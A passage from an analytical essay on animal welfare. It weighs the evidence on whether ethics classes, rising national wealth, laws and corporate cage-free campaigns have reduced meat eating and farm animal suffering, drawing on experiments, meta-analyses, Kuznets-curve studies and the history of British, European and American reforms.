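In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) then tested the question directly. Beforehand, Singer and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

A 2017 study at the University of California, Riverside, involved 1,332 students in four introductory philosophy courses. For one week, about half of the discussion groups read a ten-page essay by James Rachels arguing that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other groups read an essay by Peter Singer on giving to charity. Each group discussed its essay for 50 minutes, and students could also watch a related video. About a week later, 43 per cent of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed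 meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the others.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. They looked separately at purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most snacks and drinks.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a second experiment in autumn 2019, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023). All 730 students studied the ethics of meat, and about half also watched an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, far fewer than planned, and compared these with receipts from 226 students outside the courses. The table shows the results for purchases of at least $4.99.

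| Group | Number of purchases | Share with meat before | Share with meat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, studied meat | 3,206 | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| 2017, studied charity | 2,775 | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| 2019, studied meat with film | 671 | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| 2019, studied meat without film | 672 | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 2,399 | 52.0% | 53.0% |

The drop in 2017 came from many students eating slightly less meat. When Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked every purchase by 38 students who rarely bought meat after the class, they found only one who seemed to have become a vegetarian. The effect did not fade during the weeks they had data for.

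It is harder to say how much of this was due to reasoning. In 2017, students' opinions about the ethics of factory-farmed meat had a correlation of only −0.13 with the share of meat in their later purchases, which explains less than 2 per cent of the variation between students. In 2019, opinion shifted at least as much without the film as with it. Larger meat purchases fell by 15 points among students who saw the film and by only 3 among those who did not, and the 3-point drop could easily be due to chance. When all purchases are counted, students who did not see the film also bought less meat, but this result was only just statistically significant. The argument therefore seems to have changed students' opinions, but the film may have done more than the argument to change what they bought.

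Students also influenced one another. At the end of the 2019 class, 39 per cent pledged anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, but the share ranged from 5 per cent in one discussion group to 79 per cent in another. One teaching assistant said that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, and that this seemed to encourage the rest.

The results from the charity groups are another reason for caution. Singer asks readers in his essay to extend a concern they already have, for a child in danger nearby, to children far away. Students who read it were slightly less likely than those who had studied meat to say they would avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have resented the demand or realised how much Singer counts as a luxury. Either way, someone who sees that her habits conflict with her principles can give up the principles instead of changing her habits.

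The receipts are also limited as evidence. Schwitzgebel and colleagues could not assign students to groups fully at random, and in 2017 vegetarians led all the meat discussions. In 2019, though, students with non-vegetarian teachers cut back on meat about as much as those with vegetarian ones. The 2017 students also received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and among those who used them, 10 per cent in each group chose something without meat. But only about a third used them, so a difference of up to six percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The same three philosophers ran both experiments on one Californian campus.

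The closest thing to an independent replication is a 2020 study, described by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in which Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught economics students at Occidental College about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it. The class did not use moral arguments about animals. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of these students' purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. But in a 2023 follow-up, Jalil and colleagues reported a reduction that lasted three years, so it is unclear how long the effect of a single class persists.

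### Larger trials of persuasion

Green, Smith and Mathur (2025), in *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomised studies with about 87,000 participants. They included only trials that measured what people ate at least a day after the intervention began. The 112 interventions, which included leaflets, films, lectures and redesigned menus, reduced meat eating by an average of 0.07 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another). That is enough to move someone from the middle of the range of meat eating to about the 47th percentile.

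Appeals to animal welfare had an average effect of 0.03, compared with 0.08 for health and 0.09 for the environment. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures. When Green and colleagues corrected for this, the average effect of all interventions fell to 0.01, which they could not distinguish from zero.

The drop among the 2017 Riverside students was large by comparison. When about half of purchases contain meat, the standard deviation for a single purchase is about 0.5, so a fall of 6.3 points is roughly 0.13 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because trials that measure each person's whole diet have a different spread. A class may work better than a leaflet because students spend an hour on the argument and have to discuss it with others. Larger trials might also find a smaller effect.

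Two reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, faulted the analysis. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objected to how it handled missing data, to guesses about effect sizes and to the lack of a serious check for bias in the individual studies. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1* (2025) of the same paper praised the statistics but criticised the literature search, which relied on earlier reviews and Google Scholar instead of standard databases. The average may be somewhat wrong. But when Green and colleagues added 22 studies with weaker methods, it rose to 0.2, so less careful research seems to have overstated how well persuasion works.

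Campaigns against red and processed meat did better, with an average effect of 0.25, but these studies did not measure whether people ate more chicken and fish instead. If people did, the result could be worse for animals, because it takes many more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat.

### Concern for one group and concern for another

On Singer's account, people who have widened their concern once should find it easier to do so again. Anthis and Paez think this has happened, and point to reformers who took up several causes. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill supported the abolition of slavery, equality for women and moral consideration for animals. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign against the slave trade in Parliament, helped to found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. But later generations remember these men partly because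 they were right about several things at once, so they may not be typical. Few if any antislavery leaders regarded freed people as their equals, so concern about one wrong done to a group did not reliably extend even to other wrongs done to the same group.

Anthis and Paez also rely on psychological surveys. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) found that speciesism, or discrimination on the basis of species, tends to correlate with racism, sexism and other prejudices, and with social dominance orientation, a general preference for some groups ranking above others. Costello and Hodson (2014) found more racial prejudice among children and adults who believed in a sharp division between superior humans and inferior animals.

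We would expect these correlations if learning to respect one group led people to respect the next, but also if some people disliked hierarchies of every kind. In that case, persuading someone to give up a racial prejudice might not change his view of pigs. The surveys also compare different people at one time, so we can't learn from them how a society changes. Racism could fall across a country while concern for animals stayed the same, even if the least racist people were still the ones who cared most about animals.

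Experiments provide better evidence that concern for one group can influence concern for another, at least briefly and in answers to questions. *When Closing the Human-Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian, Costello, Loughnan and Hodson, 2012) found that people extended more concern to animals after comparing animals to humans, but not after comparing humans to animals. The framing of the comparison also affected concern for marginalised groups of people. These results are less clearly evidence of reasoning. If animals resemble humans then humans resemble animals, so someone following the logic alone should respond to both comparisons in the same way.

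Research on children raises a different problem for the idea that people extend moral concern by reasoning. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom (2021) asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save in imaginary emergencies. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs over one person. Almost all the adults chose one person over even a hundred dogs or pigs. McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022) also found that children aged nine to eleven in England thought farm animals should be treated better than adults thought they should be.

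The children had presumably not worked through an argument about impartiality. Wilks and colleagues suggest that people learn from their society to rank humans far above animals. If so, a society could teach this ranking less strongly, and concern for animals might grow without anyone having to create it from scratch. But adults may also have reasons for their ranking, such as the belief that people have more to lose by dying. And most of the children presumably ate meat, so their answers may be as poor a guide to their conduct as adults' answers are.

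### How much reasoning does alone

Average effects probably understate what arguments can do, because movements start with a few unusual people. The primatologist Jane Goodall and Ingrid Newkirk, a co-founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, both say they became vegetarians after reading *Animal Liberation*. If one reader in ten thousand goes on to found an organisation, an experiment on a few hundred students will almost certainly include no such reader.

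Even so, those readers then have to organise. The four Quakers who protested in Germantown in 1688 already had a good argument against slavery, and their fellow Quakers took most of a century to act on it. The case for animals is also simple, and enough people have thought of it that someone would very likely have made it sooner or later. It is therefore hard to believe that concern for animals could never have arisen, but this gives us little reason to expect a society to change its laws or diet without campaigners, or by any particular date.

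Small changes in behaviour could still help many animals. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if everyone in the United States ate 3 per cent less meat, farmers would raise and kill 256 million fewer land animals a year. A class taken by every student might achieve part of that reduction, if its effect lasted and also occurred outside California. But this would not happen by default, because someone would first have to persuade schools and universities to teach the class.

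## Whether richer societies protect animals more

Argument mostly fails to change how people treat animals, but rising wealth might. Without anyone having to teach them, people may come to care about animals, and to pay for better treatment, simply because their own lives have become secure. Testing this idea requires looking separately at attitudes, laws, and the number and treatment of farm animals.

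### Security and values

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued, from surveys that began in 1970, that people give lasting priority to whatever was scarce while they were growing up. People who grew up with hunger or war put order and income first, while those who grew up safe tend to take both for granted and care more about freedom, self-expression and the environment. A country's values then change as younger generations replace older ones, so they should lag behind its wealth by decades.

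Christian Welzel developed a more general theory in *Freedom Rising* (2013). As Alexander, Welzel and Inglehart (2013) summarise it, the process starts when ordinary people live longer, get more schooling, and have wider access to information and better technology. Freedom then becomes more useful to them, since a literate person with savings can do more with a free press than a hungry labourer can. They therefore come to value freedom more, for others as well as themselves, and push their governments to guarantee it.

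Franklin, Tranter and White, in *Explaining Support for Animal Rights*, think it reasonable to apply Inglehart's theory to animals, although he seems not to have written about them. This requires an extra step, because more schooling helps women to use and demand new freedoms, but it helps hens only if the people who receive it become more generous towards hens.

Surveys give the extension some support, though they suggest that security matters more than income. *Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 countries and found smaller moral circles where people trusted one another less, felt that society was breaking down and perceived more inequality, all of which can happen in a rich country. Faunalytics' *Improved Animal Welfare Is Related To Income Equality* summarises a 2013 study in which the more equal high-income countries ate less meat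 and had stricter animal laws, though the link with laws did not hold across American states. *Animals Are People Too* (Park and Valentino, 2019) found that Americans who support human rights more strongly also tend to support animal rights, and that state laws show the same pattern.

Even under this theory, some values change late. Alexander and colleagues note that reproductive freedoms met unusually long resistance, but support for them then rose faster than support for other freedoms. Concern for animals could be another late case, though no evidence could refute the theory if every failure to change counts as a delay.

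People's stated concern for farm animals appears to depend only slightly on wealth. According to Works in Progress' *Will farm animals always suffer?* (2026), between 70 and 90 per cent of people in countries as different as Sudan and Singapore say that farm animals suffer and that their welfare matters. Willingness to pay does rise with income. In European surveys, 42 per cent of the poorest fifth say they would pay more for higher-welfare products, compared with 72 per cent of the richest fifth. However, this comparison is between people within Europe, not between societies, and it relies on what they say they would pay.

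### A curve that rises and then falls

The economist Simon Kuznets suggested in 1955 that inequality rises when a country begins to industrialise and falls once it is richer. Economists later found similar curves for some kinds of pollution. Frank (2008), in *Is there an "animal welfare Kuznets curve"?*, proposed that harm to animals also grows with the economy at first and then declines. Kindness to animals might be a luxury that richer people can afford, and richer economies can invest more in substitutes for meat.

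Researchers usually test for such a curve with a quadratic equation,

H = a + bY + cY²,

where H is a measure of harm and Y is income per person. If b is positive and c is negative, harm peaks at

Y = −b / (2c).

A negative c is only weak evidence that harm ever falls. Harm that keeps rising, but ever more slowly, can also produce a negative c, especially if few countries are rich enough to lie beyond the supposed peak.

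Frank's results were mixed. Holst and Martens report in *Determinants of Animal Protection Policy* that his evidence was strongest for companion animals, for which he had only American data, and that he found no similar improvement for farm animals. They also describe a Finnish study that found no peak in the number of farm animals slaughtered between 1975 and 2008, although income per person roughly doubled.

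Larger studies have mostly found a peak, but at incomes few countries have reached. *Is there an Animal Food Kuznets Curve, and does it matter?* (2025) estimates one for meat protein, and Kmetkova and Scasny (2022) estimate one for the share of animal foods in the diet. Olsson and Alexandrie's bachelor's thesis, *A Beef with Growth?* (2019), estimates one for the years farm animals spend in agriculture to feed each person. The table adds two earlier studies whose results Olsson and Alexandrie converted to 2011 prices. Some rows use different base years, so small differences between them mean little.

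| Measure of harm | Data | Income per person at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Meat eaten (Cole and McCoskey) | 1980–2009 | $41,895–50,563 |
| Meat eaten (Vranken and colleagues) | 1970–2007 | $40,312–61,043 |
| Meat protein | 79 countries, 1991–2018 | $42,923 |
| Animal foods as a share of the diet | worldwide | about $81,500 |
| Years of farm animals' lives | 155 countries, 1992–2013 | $66,539–115,544 |

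The curve reconstructed from the published figures predicts that, with other conditions at their average, each person eats about 12 grams of meat protein a day in a country with an income of $5,000, 20 grams at $20,000 and 25 grams at the peak. At $60,000 it still predicts 22 grams, the same as at $26,000. Growth beyond the peak would therefore undo little of the earlier increase. The income effect also varies greatly between countries, with a standard deviation larger than the average effect.

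Olsson and Alexandrie's measure is closer to what matters for animals, because it counts the time they spend on farms rather than the weight of their meat. Chicken dominates their results because the average American's yearly diet requires 3.3 years on farms for chickens raised for meat and one year for laying hens, but only about a third of a year for pigs and cattle together.

A curve with no peak fitted the researchers' data better than the quadratic one. In this curve, each doubling of income adds the same amount of animal life per person. The researchers misstate the size of this effect, linking a 1 per cent rise in income to between 112 and 216 extra days of animal life per person. Their coefficients imply only one or two extra days for a 1 per cent rise, and between 78 and 150 for a doubling. They also leave out fish, so they probably understate how many more animals people farm as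 incomes grow.

### More chickens and more fish

Growth also changes how farmers keep animals. Works in Progress reports that chicken farming starts to industrialise once average income reaches about $1,000. By $10,000 most of a country's chickens live in battery cages, and above $30,000 nearly all its pigs live in large sheds. In 2022 a 26-storey pig farm opened in Ezhou, China, with tens of thousands of pigs on each floor.

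The world's meat supply per person rose from about 23 kilograms in 1961 to 43 in 2021, and egg consumption per person more than doubled. South Korea's meat supply per person grew about twentyfold over the same period.

People now slaughter more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year, most of them chickens. Fish are harder to count because official statistics record their weight rather than their number. Olsson and Alexandrie cite an estimate from 2012 of 37 to 120 billion farmed fish killed each year, and Alison Mood and colleagues later estimated 78 to 171 billion for 2019. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimated in 2019 that roughly three-quarters of farmed land animals and nearly all farmed fish lived on factory farms. These shares are uncertain because they depend on how one defines a factory farm.

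Meat consumption per person seems to have peaked in about ten European countries, but a smaller weight of meat can still come from more animals. According to Works in Progress, the average German's diet in 1980 required the slaughter of about ten animals a year, including six chickens and one and a half pigs. By 2022 Germans ate a fifth less meat, but each person's diet required about twenty animals a year, including 14 chickens, six farmed fish and slightly less than one pig.

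Works in Progress suggests total farm animal suffering is plausibly falling in New Zealand, and perhaps in Germany and Sweden. This may be true of the past few years, but for it to be true of Germany since 1980, average suffering per animal would have had to fall by about half, if we count a chicken or fish equally with a pig. Cage bans could not have caused much of that decline, because most chickens raised for meat live on shed floors and were never caged.

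### Who passes animal laws

The Animal Protection Index, published by the charity World Animal Protection, grades the animal laws and policies of 50 countries from A to G. Experts score fifteen indicators covering both statutes and enforcement bodies. The index does not measure how well animals live, and the 2014 edition did not explain how the scores combined into a grade. It mainly covers the largest producers of meat, eggs and dairy, so it leaves out many small and very poor countries.

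Richer countries tend to receive better grades. But when Holst and Martens analysed the 2014 index for 48 countries, income made no detectable difference once they accounted for democracy, civic activism and the number of animal protection organisations per unit of land. Each extra point on a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy went with 44 per cent higher odds of a better grade, and each doubling of the number of organisations per unit of land went with 91 per cent higher odds.

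Wealth may still matter. Income and the number of animal organisations were closely correlated, at 0.72. If wealth helps fund these organisations, holding their number constant hides that part of its effect. At the *AGI & Animals Symposium*, Hannah McKay of the research organisation Rethink Priorities listed extra resources as one way prosperity might benefit animals, since spending on their welfare is now tiny compared with the meat industry. But a public that cares about animals might also both found organisations and elect politicians who pass animal laws, in which case the comparison overstates the organisations' effect. Holst and Martens' count also treats a pet shelter and a lobbying group alike. They add that with so few countries, their method could have missed a real effect of income.

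The sociologist Mike Zapp links the growing place of animals in constitutions and laws to a cultural change, the rise of elaborate models of animals as beings with dignity, sentience and even some rights. If governments copy these models from one another, as they copied women's suffrage, a country can adopt a modern animal law long before its farms treat animals differently.

### Britain, Japan, the United States and India

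A comparison of four countries shows how poorly income predicts animal protection. The figures below are approximate. Income is the World Bank's measure, adjusted for local prices. The meat figures come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and exclude fish. The grades are from the 2020 edition of the index, in which no country received an A.

| Country | Income per person | Meat per person per year | Hens outside cages | Index grade |
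|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $60,000 | 80 kg | 82% | B |
| Japan | $50,000 | 55 kg | under 10% | E |
| United States | $85,000 | 125 kg | 45% | D |
| India | $11,000 | 5 kg | a minority | C |

Britain and Japan have fairly similar incomes, but Japan's animal protection grade is three steps lower. Japan still eats less meat than Britain, partly because its people eat more fish. The United States is much richer than either, but its law is weaker than Britain's and it eats the most meat of the three.

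India's income per person is about an eighth of America's, but India has a better grade for animal protection. Indians also eat far less meat than their income would suggest. The curve for meat protein predicts about 15 grams per person a day at India's income, whereas the 5 kilograms of meat the average Indian eats in a year provides about 2 grams a day.

Religion is a large part of the explanation. Hindu, Jain and Buddhist traditions teach *ahimsa*, avoiding harm to living beings, and many Hindus associate vegetarian food with ritual purity and high caste. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, 39 per cent of Indian adults called themselves vegetarian and 81 per cent limited meat in some way. But religion may not explain the whole gap. Bangladesh, which has a Muslim majority and a similar income, eats about as little meat as India, though much more fish. Pakistan, which is poorer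 than both, eats roughly three times as much meat as India.

Political campaigns helped turn part of this restraint into law. From the late nineteenth century, movements to protect cows united many Hindus, often against Muslims, who ate beef and sacrificed cattle. India's constitution directs the states to work towards banning the slaughter of cows, calves and other cattle used for milk or labour, and most states now ban cow slaughter. In recent years vigilantes have killed people, most of them Muslims, whom they accused of slaughtering or trading cattle. The link that Park and Valentino found between respect for human rights and respect for animals therefore does not hold everywhere.

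Indian law has done much less for chickens. They supply about half of the country's meat, and most of its commercial laying hens live in cages. According to government figures, India produced about 5 eggs per person in 1950–51 and 103 in 2023–24. The main cruelty law, passed in 1960, sets a fine of 10 to 50 rupees for a first offence, which is less than one US dollar. India shows that a society can restrain its meat eating without first becoming rich, but also that this restraint may protect only some species.

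### Why people can care and still eat more meat

One explanation for high concern alongside high consumption is that few people in rich countries see how animals live or die. If distance from farms raises consumption, then consumption should rise as people move to cities. Olsson and Alexandrie found that an extra ten percentage points of urban population was associated with about three more months of farm animal life per person each year. But most of this effect disappeared, and the rest was no longer statistically significant, once they accounted for trends common to all countries. The Californian students who cut back on meat after watching factory-farm footage are better evidence that distance matters. Distance may make suffering easier to ignore, but it does not explain why people want meat. South Koreans lived much closer to farms in 1961 than they do now, and they ate little meat then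 mainly because they were poor.

Another explanation is that people can express concern for animals for free, but acting on it is often expensive. Cage-free eggs cost only one or two cents more each to produce, or between $3 and $6 a year for an American who eats about 280 eggs. Many rich countries have been willing to pay that. The cultivated chicken now on sale, which is 3 per cent animal cells and 97 per cent plant ingredients, costs roughly ten times as much as ordinary chicken, and meat alternatives have less than 2 per cent of the market. This suggests that people act on their concern when it is cheap to do so. However, Japanese shoppers could also afford a few extra dollars a year for eggs, so a low price is not enough by itself.

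Companies respond to costs too. When eight British fast-food chains dropped their pledges on chicken welfare, they cited supply shortages, demand shocks and the reforms' effect on the climate. The farm animal newsletter of Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expresses doubt that these obstacles would have stopped the chains if the reforms had been profitable.

Cheap meat best explains the growth in the number of farmed animals. According to Works in Progress, a pound of chicken cost an American factory worker over thirty minutes' wages in 1946 and costs four minutes' wages today. The study of 79 countries found no significant effect of price on how much meat people ate, but its price index tracked only the most popular product in each country, so it would miss a shift from beef to chicken. Factory farming also lowers the price of chicken, which increases demand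 and leads to more factory farming.

### What wealth makes possible

At most income levels that countries have reached, growth harms animals, because it lets people buy more meat and lets farmers build the sheds that make meat cheap. Wealth also seems to make stricter laws and better conditions on farms possible, but it doesn't guarantee them. Works in Progress finds no poor country where treatment has improved and meat eating has fallen enough to reduce total suffering. Japan, South Korea and the United States are rich but have done less than some of their peers. Part of the difference seems to depend on whether a country has campaigners and politicians who answer to them, though the evidence comes from comparing countries at a single point in time.

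Growth alone could still help animals eventually, but it might take decades. On the estimates above, a country with an income of $20,000 per person, close to the world average, growing at 2 per cent a year would reach the peak for meat protein after 39 years and the peak for years lived by farm animals after 61 to 89 years. If the curve that fitted Olsson and Alexandrie's data better is right, growth alone would never reduce the number of animals.

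## How animal-protection reforms were won

Animals depend on people for reform, but those people need not be campaigners. A farmer might give up cages because another system pays better, and a minister might ban them because voters already expect it. To judge how much campaigners mattered, we have to ask who else would have brought about each reform, and when.

### The first British laws

In April 1800 Sir William Pulteney asked the House of Commons to ban bull-baiting, a sport in which dogs attacked a tethered bull. The Commons rejected his bill by 43 votes to 41. One opponent, William Windham, objected that the ban would take away a pleasure of the poor while the rich went on hunting. In 1809 Lord Erskine, who had been Lord Chancellor in the ministry that abolished the slave trade, proposed a wider ban on wanton cruelty to animals. The Lords passed his bill, but the Commons rejected it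 by 37 votes to 27.

Richard Martin, an Irish landowner and MP, succeeded in getting an animal-cruelty law through Parliament in 1822. Martin's Act let magistrates fine people up to £5 for cruelly beating or ill-treating horses, cattle or sheep. The Act made nobody responsible for finding offenders, and London had no professional police force until 1829, so Martin brought prosecutions himself. In 1824 Arthur Broome, a clergyman, called the meeting that founded the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. The society paid inspectors to watch markets and streets, and took 63 people to court in its first year.

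Several of its founders were abolitionists, including Wilberforce and Thomas Fowell Buxton, who chaired the meeting and later led the parliamentary campaign for the Act of 1833. In 1835 Joseph Pease, a Quaker MP, won a further Act banning bull-baiting and cockfighting. The overlap between abolitionists and animal-protection reformers fits Singer's account, but these men also belonged to a small group of religious reformers who joined one another's committees, so friendship may explain the overlap as much as logic does.

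Parliament would probably have passed some law against cruelty without Martin. Pulteney had lost by two votes and Erskine by ten, so Parliament was close to a majority before Martin tried. In the United States, Maine banned the cruel beating of horses and cattle in 1821, a year before his Act, and New York passed a similar law in 1828. Maine's legislators may have known of Erskine's speeches, but they had no British Act to copy. Without Martin, Britain's first cruelty law might have come ten or twenty years later. Enforcement depended much more on campaigners, because for years hardly anyone else brought cases.

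### An exception for farming

These laws required little change from the people who passed them. Most of the carters and drovers whom the inspectors prosecuted could not vote, and hunting stayed legal.

Farming became the largest exception. British courts came to define cruelty as unnecessary suffering, so judges had to decide what suffering farming required. In *Ford v Wiley* (1889), two judges held that a farmer had broken the law by sawing off the horns of his cattle, because the extra profit did not justify the pain. But such strict rulings were rare, and the Protection of Animals Act of 1911 exempted killing animals for food unless the killer caused unnecessary suffering.

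Most American states later exempted any customary farming practice from their cruelty laws. Under such a rule, a painful method becomes legal once enough farmers use it. So when egg producers moved their hens into cages in the mid-twentieth century, more than a century of cruelty law did almost nothing to stop them.

Farmers had a strong economic reason to move hens into cages. Open Philanthropy's *Despite setbacks, battery cages are on the retreat* describes a 1931 experiment in which Milton Arndt, a Pennsylvania metalworker, kept 220 hens outdoors and 220 in rows of indoor cages. The caged hens ate less and laid more. A farmer who refused cages would therefore have had higher costs than his neighbours, and competition alone would not have ended caging.

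### Cages in Britain and Europe

Ruth Harrison, a British Quaker, began studying intensive farming after a campaign group put a leaflet through her door. Her book *Animal Machines* (1964) described battery cages for hens and narrow crates for veal calves. A newspaper serialised it, and within months the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell.

Brambell's committee reported in 1965 that welfare includes an animal's feelings as well as its physical health. It wanted every farm animal to have enough room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs. But it proposed bigger cages with fewer hens in each, rather than a ban on cages. A 1968 Act made it an offence to cause livestock on farms unnecessary pain or distress, and left the detailed standards to advisory codes. Cages kept spreading, and by about 1980 they held more than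 90% of British hens.

Plant's argument about Singer applies to Harrison too. The leaflet shows that other people already had the idea, so someone else would probably have written a similar book. But her book seems to have made the inquiry happen sooner. It had much less effect on how farmers kept hens over the next fifteen years, though later European rules drew on Brambell's principles.

Switzerland acted first, when about 82 per cent of voters approved an animal protection law in 1978. Under that law, the country gave up battery cages by 1992. The European Community began by setting a minimum space per hen in 1986. Compassion in World Farming, which the British dairy farmer Peter Roberts had founded in 1967, lobbied for further reform alongside groups in other countries. In 1996 the Community's scientific advisers reported that barren cages, which contain only wire, food and water, seriously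 harmed hens.

Agriculture ministers adopted Directive 1999/74/EC three years later. It banned barren cages from 2012 but allowed "enriched" ones with a nest, a perch, litter and at least 750 square centimetres per hen, about a fifth more than the area of a sheet of A4 paper. Producers had more than twelve years to prepare, but about a dozen member states still missed the deadline.

Falling profits cannot explain the directive, because barren cages were still the cheapest way to produce eggs. Scientific evidence may have mattered more, but ministers asked for it because the treatment of hens had already become a political issue. Without campaigners, a few countries with strong animal protection traditions might still have acted alone, but it is less likely that they could have persuaded the rest, whose farmers would have paid for the change.

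European producers have since gone beyond the directive. According to Open Philanthropy, 62 per cent of European hens were cage-free in 2025, up from about 44 per cent a decade earlier. In Britain, the share rose from about 50 to 82 per cent. Part of the reason may be that the EU requires a code on every egg showing how the farmer kept the hen, which helps shoppers and supermarkets avoid eggs from caged hens. The EU promised to propose a ban on enriched cages but has not yet banned them.

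### American ballot measures

The United States has no federal law on how farmers house hens or pigs, so campaigners turned to the states. In about half of them, citizens who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law to a popular vote.

| Year | State | Animals covered | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Florida | Breeding pigs | 55% |
| 2006 | Arizona | Breeding pigs, veal calves | 62% |
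| 2008 | California (Proposition 2) | Hens, breeding pigs, veal calves | 63% |
| 2016 | Massachusetts | Hens, breeding pigs, veal calves | 78% |
| 2018 | California (Proposition 12) | Hens, breeding pigs, veal calves | 63% |

Proposition 2 required that hens have room to turn around and spread their wings, and some producers responded with larger cages. Proposition 12 required cage-free housing from 2022. It also banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from farms that did not meet its standards, wherever those farms were. California eats about 13 per cent of the country's pork and raises hardly any, so the pork rules mostly affected farmers in other states. Their trade associations sued, arguing that one state should not regulate farming in the others. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*.

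Poultry Times lists ten states with cage-free laws: Arizona, California, Colorado, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nevada, Oregon, Rhode Island, Utah and Washington. All except Rhode Island let citizens propose laws directly. New York has no such law, though its voters are unlikely to care much less about hens than voters in Massachusetts. The important difference seems to be that campaigners in Massachusetts could bypass the legislature. Even where legislators wrote the law, egg producers sometimes accepted it because they feared a stricter ballot measure.

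The comparison is imperfect because many states that allow initiatives are in the West and produce few eggs, so they had less to lose. Iowa, the largest egg producer, has no initiatives and no ban. Ohio, another large producer, does allow initiatives, but farm groups there used the ballot first. In 2009, 64 per cent of Ohio voters approved an industry-backed board to set livestock standards. Campaigners then gathered signatures for their own measure, but dropped it in exchange for an agreement that included a ban on new cage farms and left existing ones alone. Voters in Ohio and California may have had similar views about hens, but they voted on different proposals.

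### How a corporate campaign works

A ballot measure can cost millions of dollars and binds only one state. From about 2015 American campaigners put more of their effort into companies, using a method that groups elsewhere have since copied:

1. **Target.** Campaigners pick a company with a well-known brand for which eggs are a minor cost, such as a coffee chain.
2. **Demand.** They ask it in private to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a fixed date, often five to ten years away.
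3. **Escalation.** If it refuses, they go public with petitions, footage from farms, protests outside its premises and messages to its directors. They add pressure until refusing costs the company more than agreeing.
4. **Pledge.** The company publishes a commitment and the protests stop. Campaigners take the commitment to its rivals, who can now agree with less fear that a competitor will undercut them.
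5. **Monitoring.** Campaigners check what the company reports, and publicly name it if it misses the deadline or goes silent.

In the fourth step, as with antislavery petitions, joining becomes easier as others join. This helps explain how a movement with fewer than a thousand full-time advocates, by Open Philanthropy's count, won pledges from more than 2,700 companies by 2025. The Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 animal protection groups that does much of the monitoring, now counts more than 3,000 commitments.

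The alliance reports that companies have fulfilled 92 per cent of the pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, up from 89 per cent a year before (Sarfas, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*). Both figures are high partly because they exclude more than 1,000 pledges that fell due in 2025, including those of many of the largest buyers. Some companies have delayed or dropped these pledges. The rate also appears to count companies rather than eggs, so a small café chain counts as much as a supermarket.

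Open Philanthropy counted more than 1,400 fulfilled pledges in 2025, about half of all those made, though many were not yet due. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens’ welfare?* cites two earlier forecasts, one that companies would keep 48 to 84 per cent of their pledges and another that they would keep 60 per cent.

### Laws, pledges and the American flock

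Perhaps 5 per cent of American hens lived outside cages in 2010, and about 13 per cent did in the middle of the decade, when the large cage-free pledges began. Videnova (2026), in *US egg producers squeezed between cheap eggs and costly corn*, gives an average of 150.7 million cage-free hens for August 2026, almost 48 per cent of the flock. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) estimated 148.8 million for June.

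The timing suggests that campaigns caused most of this rise, but it can't show whether the pledges or the laws did more. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that companies may make commitments because legislation is coming, in which case they would have changed without a corporate campaign.

A rough calculation can separate the two. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* cites a government projection that bans on selling eggs from caged hens would cover nearly 25 per cent of Americans by 2026. Assume that everyone eats the same number of eggs and that all the eggs sold under these bans are cage-free. If x is the cage-free share in the rest of the country, then

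0.25 + 0.75x = 0.48,

which makes x about 0.31. So nearly a third of eggs would be cage-free even where shops may sell the other kind, compared with 13 per cent nationally before most of the pledges. That increase of 18 points, over three-quarters of the population, adds about 13 points to the national share.

The pledges probably explain much of those 13 points, but not necessarily all, since some shoppers would have switched anyway. Videnova also reports that producers built more cage-free housing than the market needed and now sell some cage-free eggs as ordinary ones. On these assumptions, the laws account for more of the national change than the pledges do, though campaigners pushed for both.

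Egg prices suggest why shoppers' choices alone would have changed the market slowly. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy found that the cheapest cage-free eggs at a Target supermarket in Chicago cost $4.69 a dozen, against $2.99 for eggs from caged hens, though they cost only 19 cents more to produce. In Michigan, which bans sales of eggs from caged hens, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99. A shop that offers both kinds can charge concerned customers a large premium, which discourages other customers from buying cage-free eggs.

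New rules can raise prices at first. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk (2018) estimated that California's 2015 hen-housing rules initially made eggs about a third more expensive, but that the increase had shrunk to about 9 per cent by mid-2016. By then California had about 35 per cent fewer laying hens than it would have had without the rules, so the rules moved some egg production elsewhere.

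### Comparisons across borders

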